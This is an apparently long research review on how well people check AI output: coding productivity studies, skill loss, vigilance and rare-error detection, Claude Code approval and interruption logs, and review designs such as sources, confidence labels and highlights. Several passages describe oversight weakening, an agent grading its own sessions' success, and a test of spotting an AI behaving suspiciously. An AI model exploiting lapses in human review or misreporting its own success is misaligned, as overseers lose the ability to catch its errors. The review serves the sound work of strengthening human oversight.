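*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on building software by prompting, summarizes records that the company Faros AI had gathered by May 2026 from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output.

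More bugs per developer could mean only that each developer produces more code, but this makes it harder to explain more incidents per change. Reviewers may be catching a smaller share of errors, or changes may have become larger and riskier. These records can't distinguish between those two explanations, and they don't show how many bugs and incidents the same teams would have had without AI.

The research organization METR has the best controlled evidence on whether AI saves professionals time once they have checked its work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on real tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task, and they took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

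In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimates that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with late-2025 AI (uncertainty range 38% less to 9% more), and that newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no change. *Vibe Coding* wrongly describes the first group's result as essentially unchanged, when it moved from a clear slowdown to a probable saving.

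The saving may exceed these figures, because some developers and tasks that would have benefited most never entered the experiment. In a separate progress report, METR (2026) notes that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once. That makes the time per task hard to interpret and leaves less attention for each result. Approving an agent's work can also become a habit.

Neither trial measured how many errors the developers missed. A developer who accepts a faulty change after a quick look will appear faster than one who finds and fixes the fault.

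### People who can't debug the code

Developers also use AI for work they couldn't have done before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports that 37% of 331 surveyed developers at Microsoft described such work. These developers are not experts on the resulting code and may not become experts by producing more of it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much people learn about unfamiliar code when AI helps them write it. They asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python package that none of them knew. Only some had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on how the package works, what pieces of code do and why faulty code fails.

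Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which are closest to what a reviewer has to do. The AI group finished in roughly 23 minutes and the other group in roughly 25, but that difference could easily be chance. InfoQ (2026) describes the AI group's quiz scores as 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score.

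Engineers' scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, InfoQ reports. Those who left all the coding to it finished fastest but scored 39%, and those who repeatedly had it fix errors scored lowest, according to The Decoder. The engineers chose these approaches themselves, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more capable or more curious to begin with.

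The quiz shows that people learned less in one session with a new package, but not that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. The law students who summarized their reading with Gemini had no such loss, but they were also told to read the sources. A junior engineer who copies working code without reading it may have to review a colleague's code for the same package a month later.

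People who have never programmed have even less basis for checking generated code, and there is little direct evidence on how well they check the software they build by prompting. One analyst in the study by Gu and colleagues had never written code but noticed a problem in the hotel rankings by examining the data tables. This is only one case, and the researchers had prepared tables for every main step, which most tools don't provide.

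A non-programmer could in principle answer the questions in Fakhoury and colleagues' tool, because doing so requires knowing the policy, not the code. For example, an office manager can say that a $100 order should come to $90. However, everyone in that experiment could program, so it is unclear how well this would work for people who can't.

An office manager can test generated code only against requirements they know about. A manager can list the company's discount rules but is unlikely to ask what happens when a customer types part of a database command into the name field. If the software handles customers' data or money, someone who understands such attacks has to check the code, even if it passes every test the manager could think of.

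## Whether people check less as they gain experience

Someone who has seen a tool produce hundreds of correct outputs has less reason to check the next one closely. Checking can decline in three ways, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

| What declines | Evidence that would show it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Care taken over each output within a session | People catch fewer planted errors late in the session than early on | They learn where to look and need less time |
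| Share of outputs checked over weeks or months | The same people check fewer outputs and catch fewer planted errors | The careful people leave, or the tool improves |
| The skill needed to check | People do worse without the tool than they used to, while a group that never had it does not | Tiredness, boredom or a harder test |

A drop in the time people spend is poor evidence that they are checking less. Participants in the emissions experiment went from 71 seconds per table to 48, which could reflect carelessness or practice. How people work is more informative. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors. Those who let more of the errors into their answers often skipped reading the task at the start and pasted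 in whole sections, while those who let in fewer read the task closely and edited what they pasted. An employee who drifted from careful reading to pasting whole sections would be worrying, although the researchers compared different people and did not follow anyone over time.

Finding out whether people check less over time also requires records of the same people. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that answered half the questions wrong, and logged which other web pages they opened. Whether people checked depended mainly on the person, not on the answer. Some always checked and others never did. An office's average rate of checking could therefore fall because a few careful employees moved to other jobs.

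### Attention during a long watch

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Mackworth found that people watching for occasional signals detected fewer of them after about half an hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to pay attention had no effect, which is discouraging for firms that rely on instructions such as "trust nothing and verify everything".

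Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more over time. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, become less willing to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for a while. False alarms, in this case correct outputs flagged as wrong, help distinguish these explanations. If an employee flags fewer wrong outputs and fewer correct ones, they have probably become reluctant to flag anything or are reading less. If they flag fewer wrong outputs but just as many correct ones, they are getting worse at recognizing errors.

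Reading a draft is more varied than watching a radar screen, so attention may last longer. However, the caseworkers without a chatbot became less accurate over their 45 questions.

### Errors that seldom appear

A reviewer may also miss a larger share of errors simply because errors are rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

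Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute most of this effect to people demanding stronger evidence before they report a target. People also give up sooner, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes searchers looking at fewer objects when targets are rare. Training does little to prevent this, since radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices.

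Feedback helped Mackworth's observers, but it can also make people more reluctant to report rare targets. If they are told after every picture whether they were right, they learn from a long run of correct "nothing there" answers that targets are rare. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, this reluctance increased only when people received such feedback. Someone who conscientiously checks a good tool's output learns something similar, because careful checks keep confirming that the output was fine.

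These experiments used letters, X-rays and medical images, so the percentages don't carry over to contracts or spreadsheets. But the experiments suggest that a reviewer could catch a smaller share of errors after a tool improves, even if the reviewer is no more tired or careless than before.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people make less effort when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicant's maths ability. The applications used data from an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. The AI was a prediction algorithm, not a language model. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate it was and received feedback on the first 12 applications. The table covers the other 32. Its figures for recruiters with AI are the averages for recruiters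 without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

| Advice | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Almost always right | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool. Only the group with the weaker tool differed, taking ten seconds longer. These results support a narrower conclusion than the one people often draw from the experiment, that good AI makes workers lazy.

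The evidence that the better tool led to worse decisions is weak. A gap as large as the one between 75% and 74% would arise by chance about half the time. On a score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the gap was larger and would arise by chance about 5% or 6% of the time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because recruiters read almost identical descriptions of the two tools, with one said to have performed "very well" and the other "well". He is more optimistic that the result for time would replicate. He also points out that recruiters with the 85% tool would have made better decisions if they had always followed it.

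Recruiters with the weaker tool sped up during the task, from about 33 seconds per application in the first half to 28 in the second. Their accuracy did not fall, so in this case the speedup looks like the result of practice. The weaker tool added 16 seconds per application for recruiters who had used AI advice before and 7 for the others. This is the opposite of what would be expected if experience made people careless, but only about a dozen of the experienced users received the weaker tool.

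Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows why putting in less effort can be reasonable. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and a check always reveals the right answer but takes effort that lowers the recruiter's payoff by C. If every recommendation is equally likely to be wrong, the recruiter should check only when that likelihood is greater than C. With C at 0.10, a recruiter checks a tool that is wrong 15% of the time, and no errors remain. The same recruiter doesn't check a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, so 5% of decisions are wrong. The better tool leads to more errors, yet the recruiter is better off, with an average payoff of 0.95 instead of 0.90. The employer may not be better off if a bad decision harms the employer more than the recruiter.

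### Approving less and interrupting more

The largest record of how supervision changes with experience comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code, in which the model edits files and runs commands for a programmer. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt the model while it works.

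New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the model more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the model, typically about 45 seconds long.

Automatic approval and interruptions both increased, as one would expect if people moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and so rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the model run has to step in when it goes wrong. Without the increase in interruptions, the increase in automatic approval would look like growing carelessness.

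Watching the whole task could be better supervision than approving each step, because a programmer who approves 60 commands one by one may never consider whether the finished program does what the customer wanted. It works less well for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. An office could keep step-by-step approval for actions like these without slowing down much of its work.

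However, users interrupt for reasons other than catching errors, so the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors they catch. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interrupted because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more intervention.

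The people at the two ends of the graph may also differ. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have trusted the tool more from the start. Part of the change may also come from people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

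Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the tool had improved. But Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, so a session with an error that neither the programmer nor Claude detected would count as a success.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, so it has an interest in the more favourable reading. It acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test, and that supervision may change more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

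There is very little comparable evidence from other workplaces. Customer service agents followed more of their AI assistant's suggestions as the months passed, but nobody planted errors to test whether they caught fewer. In a Microsoft Research survey of 319 knowledge workers, summarized by Rachelle Rathbone for the software company Atlassian, people with more confidence in AI put less effort into checking it, while those with more confidence in their own judgement put in more. A single survey can't establish whether confidence made people careless or whether they checked less because the tool had proved reliable on their tasks.

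### Four weeks of judging news

Researchers have to test people without the tool to find out whether they are losing a skill. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, with 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

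Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. On the new items that people judged alone straight afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Rathbone describes this as unassisted accuracy falling more than 15 points below where people started. But a loss of skill should also lower accuracy at the start of a session, before people talk to the chatbot. That accuracy fell by only 6.8 points from the first session to the last, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

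Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop came partly from tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot. People may also have grown bored by the third session. No comparison group did the same task without a chatbot, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Participants seem to have become worse at telling fake items from real ones, at least right after using the chatbot. They got worse at spotting fake items but no better at recognizing real ones. If they had only grown more reluctant to call something fake, their accuracy on real items should normally have risen.

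The share of participants' messages that agreed with the chatbot rose from 21% to 29%. Agreeing more often was sensible, because the researchers had removed in advance the six items that the chatbot got wrong. Because the chatbot's answers contained no planted errors, the experiment can't show whether people became less likely to catch its mistakes. It gives better evidence that being told the right answers for a month did not teach people to find them.

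The debugging study with junior engineers also tested only whether people failed to learn a skill, not whether they lost one they already had. Rani and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to testing loss, in which doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it without AI.

### When checking less makes sense

The share of outputs that contain an undetected error is

error rate × (1 − catch rate).

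Suppose a tool improves so that 1% of its outputs are wrong instead of 10%, and the reviewer responds by checking half as well.

| | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool, careful review | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| New tool, careful review | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| New tool, lighter review | 10 | 35% | 6.5 |

Undetected errors fall from 3% of outputs to 0.65%, even though the reviewer catches a much smaller share of errors. If a careful review takes five minutes and a lighter one takes half as long, carefully reviewing 1,000 outputs from the new tool takes an extra 2,500 minutes and catches 3.5 more errors, or about 12 hours per error. With the old tool, the same extra time would have caught 35 more errors, or about 71 minutes per error.

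This reasoning fails if the average missed error now does more than 4.6 times as much harm as before, because the office misses about a fifth as many errors. It also fails if the volume of work grows by more than that factor, which is possible when a model drafts in seconds what used to take an afternoon.

A reviewer's catch rate can also fall because the remaining errors are harder to see. Suppose 90 of the old tool's 100 errors were easy to spot, such as mistyped figures, and the reviewer caught 75% of them. The other ten were misapplied rules, and the reviewer caught 25% of those, for an overall catch rate of 70%. If the new tool makes only the ten rule errors, the catch rate drops to 25% even if the reviewer checks just as carefully, and the reviewer misses 7.5 rule errors, as before. If the reviewer then checks less carefully and catches half as many, the reviewer misses 8.75. The office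 then misses far fewer errors overall than it did with the old tool, but more rule errors, which may be the ones that lead to a fine or a lawsuit.

The tool's average accuracy can also improve while its accuracy on some tasks does not. If 50 of the 1,000 outputs are unusual cases and the tool still gets 10 of them wrong, lighter review raises the number of missed errors in those cases from 3 to 6.5. Reviewers should therefore decide separately for each task whether to check less.

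To adjust how carefully they check, staff need to know how often the tool is wrong. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew this and spent more time when using the weaker tool. The caseworkers could judge only from the suggestions, and they followed poor chatbots about as often as good ones. People seem able to adjust their effort when told how reliable a tool is, but much less able to work that out themselves.

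There is fairly good evidence that people put less effort into supervising tools they consider reliable, but much weaker evidence that they let more errors through as a result. Claude Code's users changed how they supervised it, but nobody knows what share of its mistakes they caught before or after the change.

### Planted errors, breaks and rewards

Airport security already uses something like planted errors. Threat Image Projection adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar method helps people find real targets. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback on those, students found more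 of the Ts in the original displays. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When students had to look for both T and O, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. So planted typing errors would probably not help a reviewer notice a misapplied rule.

Becker and colleagues conclude that the method works by making targets seem more common, so a few planted errors a year are unlikely to achieve much. Their extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. An office with 10 errors in 1,000 outputs would have to add 320 faulty ones to reach 25%, and make sure none of them reached a client. A smaller number might still help, but the experiment doesn't show how many would be enough.

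Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases in a breast-screening task did not improve detection compared with having two people screen. Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed in other studies, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at.

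Rewards can help if they target rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity affected detection more than reward did. A bonus for overall accuracy would give the wrong incentive, because a reviewer who accepts 1,000 outputs unread is 99% accurate if 10 of them contain errors.

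Short breaks are a better-supported remedy for tiredness. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Rotating staff between reviewing and other work might help for the same reason, but no one seems to have tested rotation or planted errors as remedies among people who review a language model's output at work.

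An office that planted as few as 20 comparable errors a month and recorded how many each team caught could see within a year whether its catch rate was falling. Approval logs can't provide the catch rate, however many sessions they cover.

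## Which output designs help people find errors

An office can also choose whether its reviewers see a bare answer or one with an explanation, links to sources, a confidence score or coloured marks over doubtful sentences. Each addition gives reviewers more information, but it may make a wrong answer more convincing.

Two numbers show whether a design helps: how it changes people's accuracy when the tool is right, and how it changes their accuracy when the tool is wrong. If e is the tool's error rate, the overall effect is

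change in accuracy = (1 − e) × change when right + e × change when wrong.

Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and a new design raises people's accuracy on its correct outputs by 5 points but lowers the share of wrong outputs they catch from 70% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points, but undetected errors also rise, from 3% of all outputs to 5%. A manager who tracks only overall accuracy would miss this increase.

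### Explanations and links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both numbers with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half the time. The suggestion came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links.

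| What came with the answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 82 seconds |

Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources helped people judge both right and wrong answers, although the improvement on right answers could be due to chance. With both explanations and sources, people caught hardly more errors than with neither.

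The best choice depends on how often the tool is wrong. If 100 answers in 1,000 were wrong and these rates held, people shown only sources would miss about 68 errors and reject 239 right answers. People shown both sources and explanations would miss about 9 more errors and reject 58 fewer right answers. At that error rate, sources alone would be better only if missing an error did nearly seven times as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

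Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When people did open one, they caught 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they did not, and took about twice as long. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with.

Even 37% is low, since the links were real and their information was mostly accurate. One reason may be that checking still took work. For the Brazil question, the links led to general pages about the populations of Brazil and South America, so the reader had to find both numbers and compare them.

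Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the Brazil question, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People caught 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 17% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions. The low catch rate is a good argument for doing so, because the contradictory explanations already contained evidence that the answers were wrong. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and people may have found those questions easier for other reasons.

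### Why a convincing explanation shows so little

Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had produced both kinds by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct. If a model can justify either answer equally well, the quality of the justification doesn't help a reader tell which answer is right.

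Probability theory puts this precisely. A reader who sees a convincing explanation should update the odds that the answer is right as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with one).

Suppose a tool is right nine times in ten, so the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. If 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, seeing one raises the odds only to 9.5 to 1. Suppose instead that a reader can find a supporting passage in the source for 90% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. Finding such a passage raises the odds to about 40 to 1.

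A non-expert can't judge an answer by how good its explanation sounds, because some explanations that convince laypeople contain mistakes a specialist would recognize. Specialists can therefore get more from an explanation. Explanations are also more useful when they include something the reader can check, such as the listed assumptions that helped analysts reject a faulty hotel ranking.

### Evidence without a verdict

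A tool can quote the relevant passages so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by asking participants to judge whether sentences from replies by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence on each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

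The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while people working alone were right about 75.1%. But it was right about only 60.5% of the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. People did better than that, so the researchers focused on these sentences and showed separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's output.

The best version showed people only search results and quotations, and hid the fact-checker's verdict. When that verdict was right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right but did clearly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

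Quotations probably did no harm because people could read them and reach a different conclusion from the fact-checker's. The fact-checker may have found good evidence and misread it, so a wrong verdict doesn't mean the quotations were bad. The result therefore doesn't show that people can cope with misleading quotations.

Another version gave people two full arguments, one for each verdict. This neither helped nor harmed them, and Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored the arguments.

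In a later round with the same pool of participants, quotations no longer made a clear difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate. By then, unaided people were right about 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, although less able participants may also have dropped out. Either way, a display that helps new staff may not help experienced staff, so an office would need to test it again after a few months.

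The researchers also combined the two approaches, using the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and a majority vote of people with quotations otherwise. This raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Compared with the fact-checker alone, the combination took roughly an hour and a half of people's time for each extra sentence judged correctly, at five or six people per sentence and about four minutes per judgement. That could be worthwhile for a figure in a prospectus but not for most office work.

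At CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 participants to check details, such as where a study took place and what it found, extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had quotations of the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation from a language model.

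The groups had similar overall accuracy, at 86%, 83% and 81%, but accepted very different shares of the answers, at 72%, 65% and 87%. Together, these figures imply the catch rates and false alarm rates below.

| Support | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| Explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 seconds |

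The group given explanations was the fastest but missed more than half of the errors. They also trusted the AI more than the other groups did. An employer who measured only speed, overall accuracy and staff confidence would probably have chosen the explanations.

However, the comparison put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had instructed that model to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong anyway. The result applies best to tools that justify their own output. A model instructed to look for errors might help people more.

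Checking answers against three paragraphs is faster than using whole articles, but false alarms use up much of the time saved. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the group given three paragraphs would flag about 40 of them, along with 151 right answers. Checking all 1,000 would take 9.2 hours, compared with 12.7 hours using whole articles. Looking up the 191 flagged answers in the whole articles would then take another 2.4 hours.

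How much the design helps also depends on the type of answer. For a single fact, such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were clearly more accurate than people with an explanation, and possibly more accurate than people with paragraphs. A reader can confirm from three paragraphs that a study took place in Scotland, but those paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check a summary of its findings.

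Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, separated the effect of a model's verdict from the effect of the reasoning behind it. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Each participant used five displays, four of which included a verdict from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time.

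| Display | Correct when the verdict was right | Correct when the verdict was wrong | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 47% | 7 seconds |
| Verdict only | 83% | 29% | 6 seconds |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 86% | 23% | 11 seconds |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 85% | 28% | 12 seconds |
| All three | 88% | 22% | 12 seconds |

Seeing GPT-4's verdict alone caused most of the harm, and adding written reasoning made people follow the verdict even more often, whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting the words that GPT-4 had counted as effective praise had no clear effect in either direction. Both additions nearly doubled the time people took without clearly improving overall accuracy. The effects were small, the task was narrow, and each person saw only four wrong verdicts per display, but the pattern for written reasoning matches the results for explanations in the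 other studies.

The trained tutors were no better than the online workers at judging praise without AI. They followed GPT-4's verdicts less often, so they caught more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct verdicts.

### Confidence labels and second answers

A tool could instead warn people when it is likely to be wrong. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as the advice to water a snake plant every day. Many answers had a label of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

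On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 and of wrong answers at 3.62. They also rated answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62, so the label affected their ratings as much as whether the answer was right. The label had about the same effect on right and wrong answers, so it can help only if the tool's confidence is usually lower when it is wrong. People gave opinions of a screenshot and didn't have to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would catch errors.

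People also disagreed about what the labels meant. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took 85% confidence to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean that 85% of the answer was right. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it. A short explanation beside the score, such as "about 15 in 100 answers with this score are wrong", would rule out some of these readings.

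Confidence scores are more reliable in some tools than in others. The Google DeepMind fact-checker's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that has since been superseded, had similar confidence whether it was right or wrong on questions across many subjects. Sending its least confident answers to people raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Before showing staff a score, an employer should compare it with a sample of checked outputs. Even a good score helps only if people act on it, and junior accountants often failed to do so with doubtful ledger entries.

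Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model's main answer was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

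The researchers interpret this as overreliance, which seems too strong because people did no worse when the model was wrong. But the display didn't clearly help them catch mistakes, which was its purpose. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. Showing the two answers in random order might weaken that habit, though it would also hide which one the model favoured.

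In another condition, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered those where the model's confidence was low. This helped with questions about long texts and web searches but not with detecting deception. When an AI system in a conversation might have been behaving suspiciously, the model produced questions about the conversation's subject, such as gardening, and none were about whether the behaviour was suspicious. Office review checklists carry a similar risk, because staff could confirm every item on a contract checklist without asking whether the contract does what the client wanted.

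### Marks and questions that slow people down

Reviewers may also miss errors because nothing on the page makes them stop. The consulting firm Accenture and MIT researchers tested whether coloured marks would help, in an experiment described in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review). The participants were business researchers at Accenture (140 of them, according to Fortune, 2024). They wrote two short company profiles, using as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

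One group saw the draft without marks. A second saw the draft with possible errors in orange and, below it, a blue section with information from the prompt that the draft had left out. A third saw all of this plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt or a known source.

| Marks | Omissions detected | Time compared with no marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – |
| Possible errors and omissions | 54% | No clear difference |
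| Possible errors, omissions and matching text | 48% | 43% longer for one profile, 61% for the other |

Listing the omissions tripled the detection rate, but people who had the list still missed nearly half. The purple highlights slowed people down without improving detection, perhaps because they drew attention to text that didn't need it.

The evidence on errors in the text is weaker. People without marks missed 31% more errors than people with marks in the first profile and 10% more in the second. These figures are relative, so if people with marks missed 20% of the errors in the first profile, people without marks missed about 26%, but if people with marks missed 60%, people without them missed about 79%.

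The marks were also more reliable than an office could expect, because Accenture's tool was hypothetical and people helped decide what to mark. Real software would mark some correct sentences and miss some false ones. The experimenters deliberately left some errors unmarked, but the article gives no separate figure for how many of those each group caught. That figure would show whether people assume unmarked text is correct, which is the main danger of this design.

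The marks did not seem to teach people what to look for. Participants in all three groups were about equally likely to agree that they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Renée Gosline sees signs of overconfidence in this result. Participants may also have relied on the marks to notice errors, in which case staff would be no better at checking a draft from a tool without marks.

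Asking people a question before they approve a draft is another way to slow them down. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task, an AI tool gave a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps), which the draft repeated.

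Before making a final judgement, some participants had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps. Others had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

Asking people to look for assumptions in the plan reduced overreliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Also asking them to imagine a change to one step was no better and may have been worse. Looking for assumptions probably worked best because it makes people compare the plan with the task they were given, which makes a missing step easier to notice, while imagining a change to one step can keep their attention on the plan itself.

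Participants nevertheless thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so staff preferences are a poor guide to which prompt an office should adopt. The experiment also gives only weak evidence about false alarms, because just two of the five tasks had no planted error and one of those was a short warm-up.

Questions and marks both add a little work before someone accepts an output, but adding work to flagging can discourage people from doing it. In the emissions experiment, people flagged fewer values when they had to type a correction for each one.

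### Software that checks first

All these designs still require a person to examine every output. Software can sometimes check outputs first and pass on only the doubtful ones. In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) built such a checker for loan covenants, the financial conditions a borrower must meet under a loan agreement.

A typical covenant limits a company's debt to three times its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). Each quarter, the lender must work out whether the company complies, how far its EBITDA could fall before it broke the limit, and how much more it could borrow. A company with $300 million of debt and $120 million of EBITDA has a ratio of 2.5, so it complies. Its EBITDA could fall by about 17%, to $100 million, or its debt could rise by $60 million.

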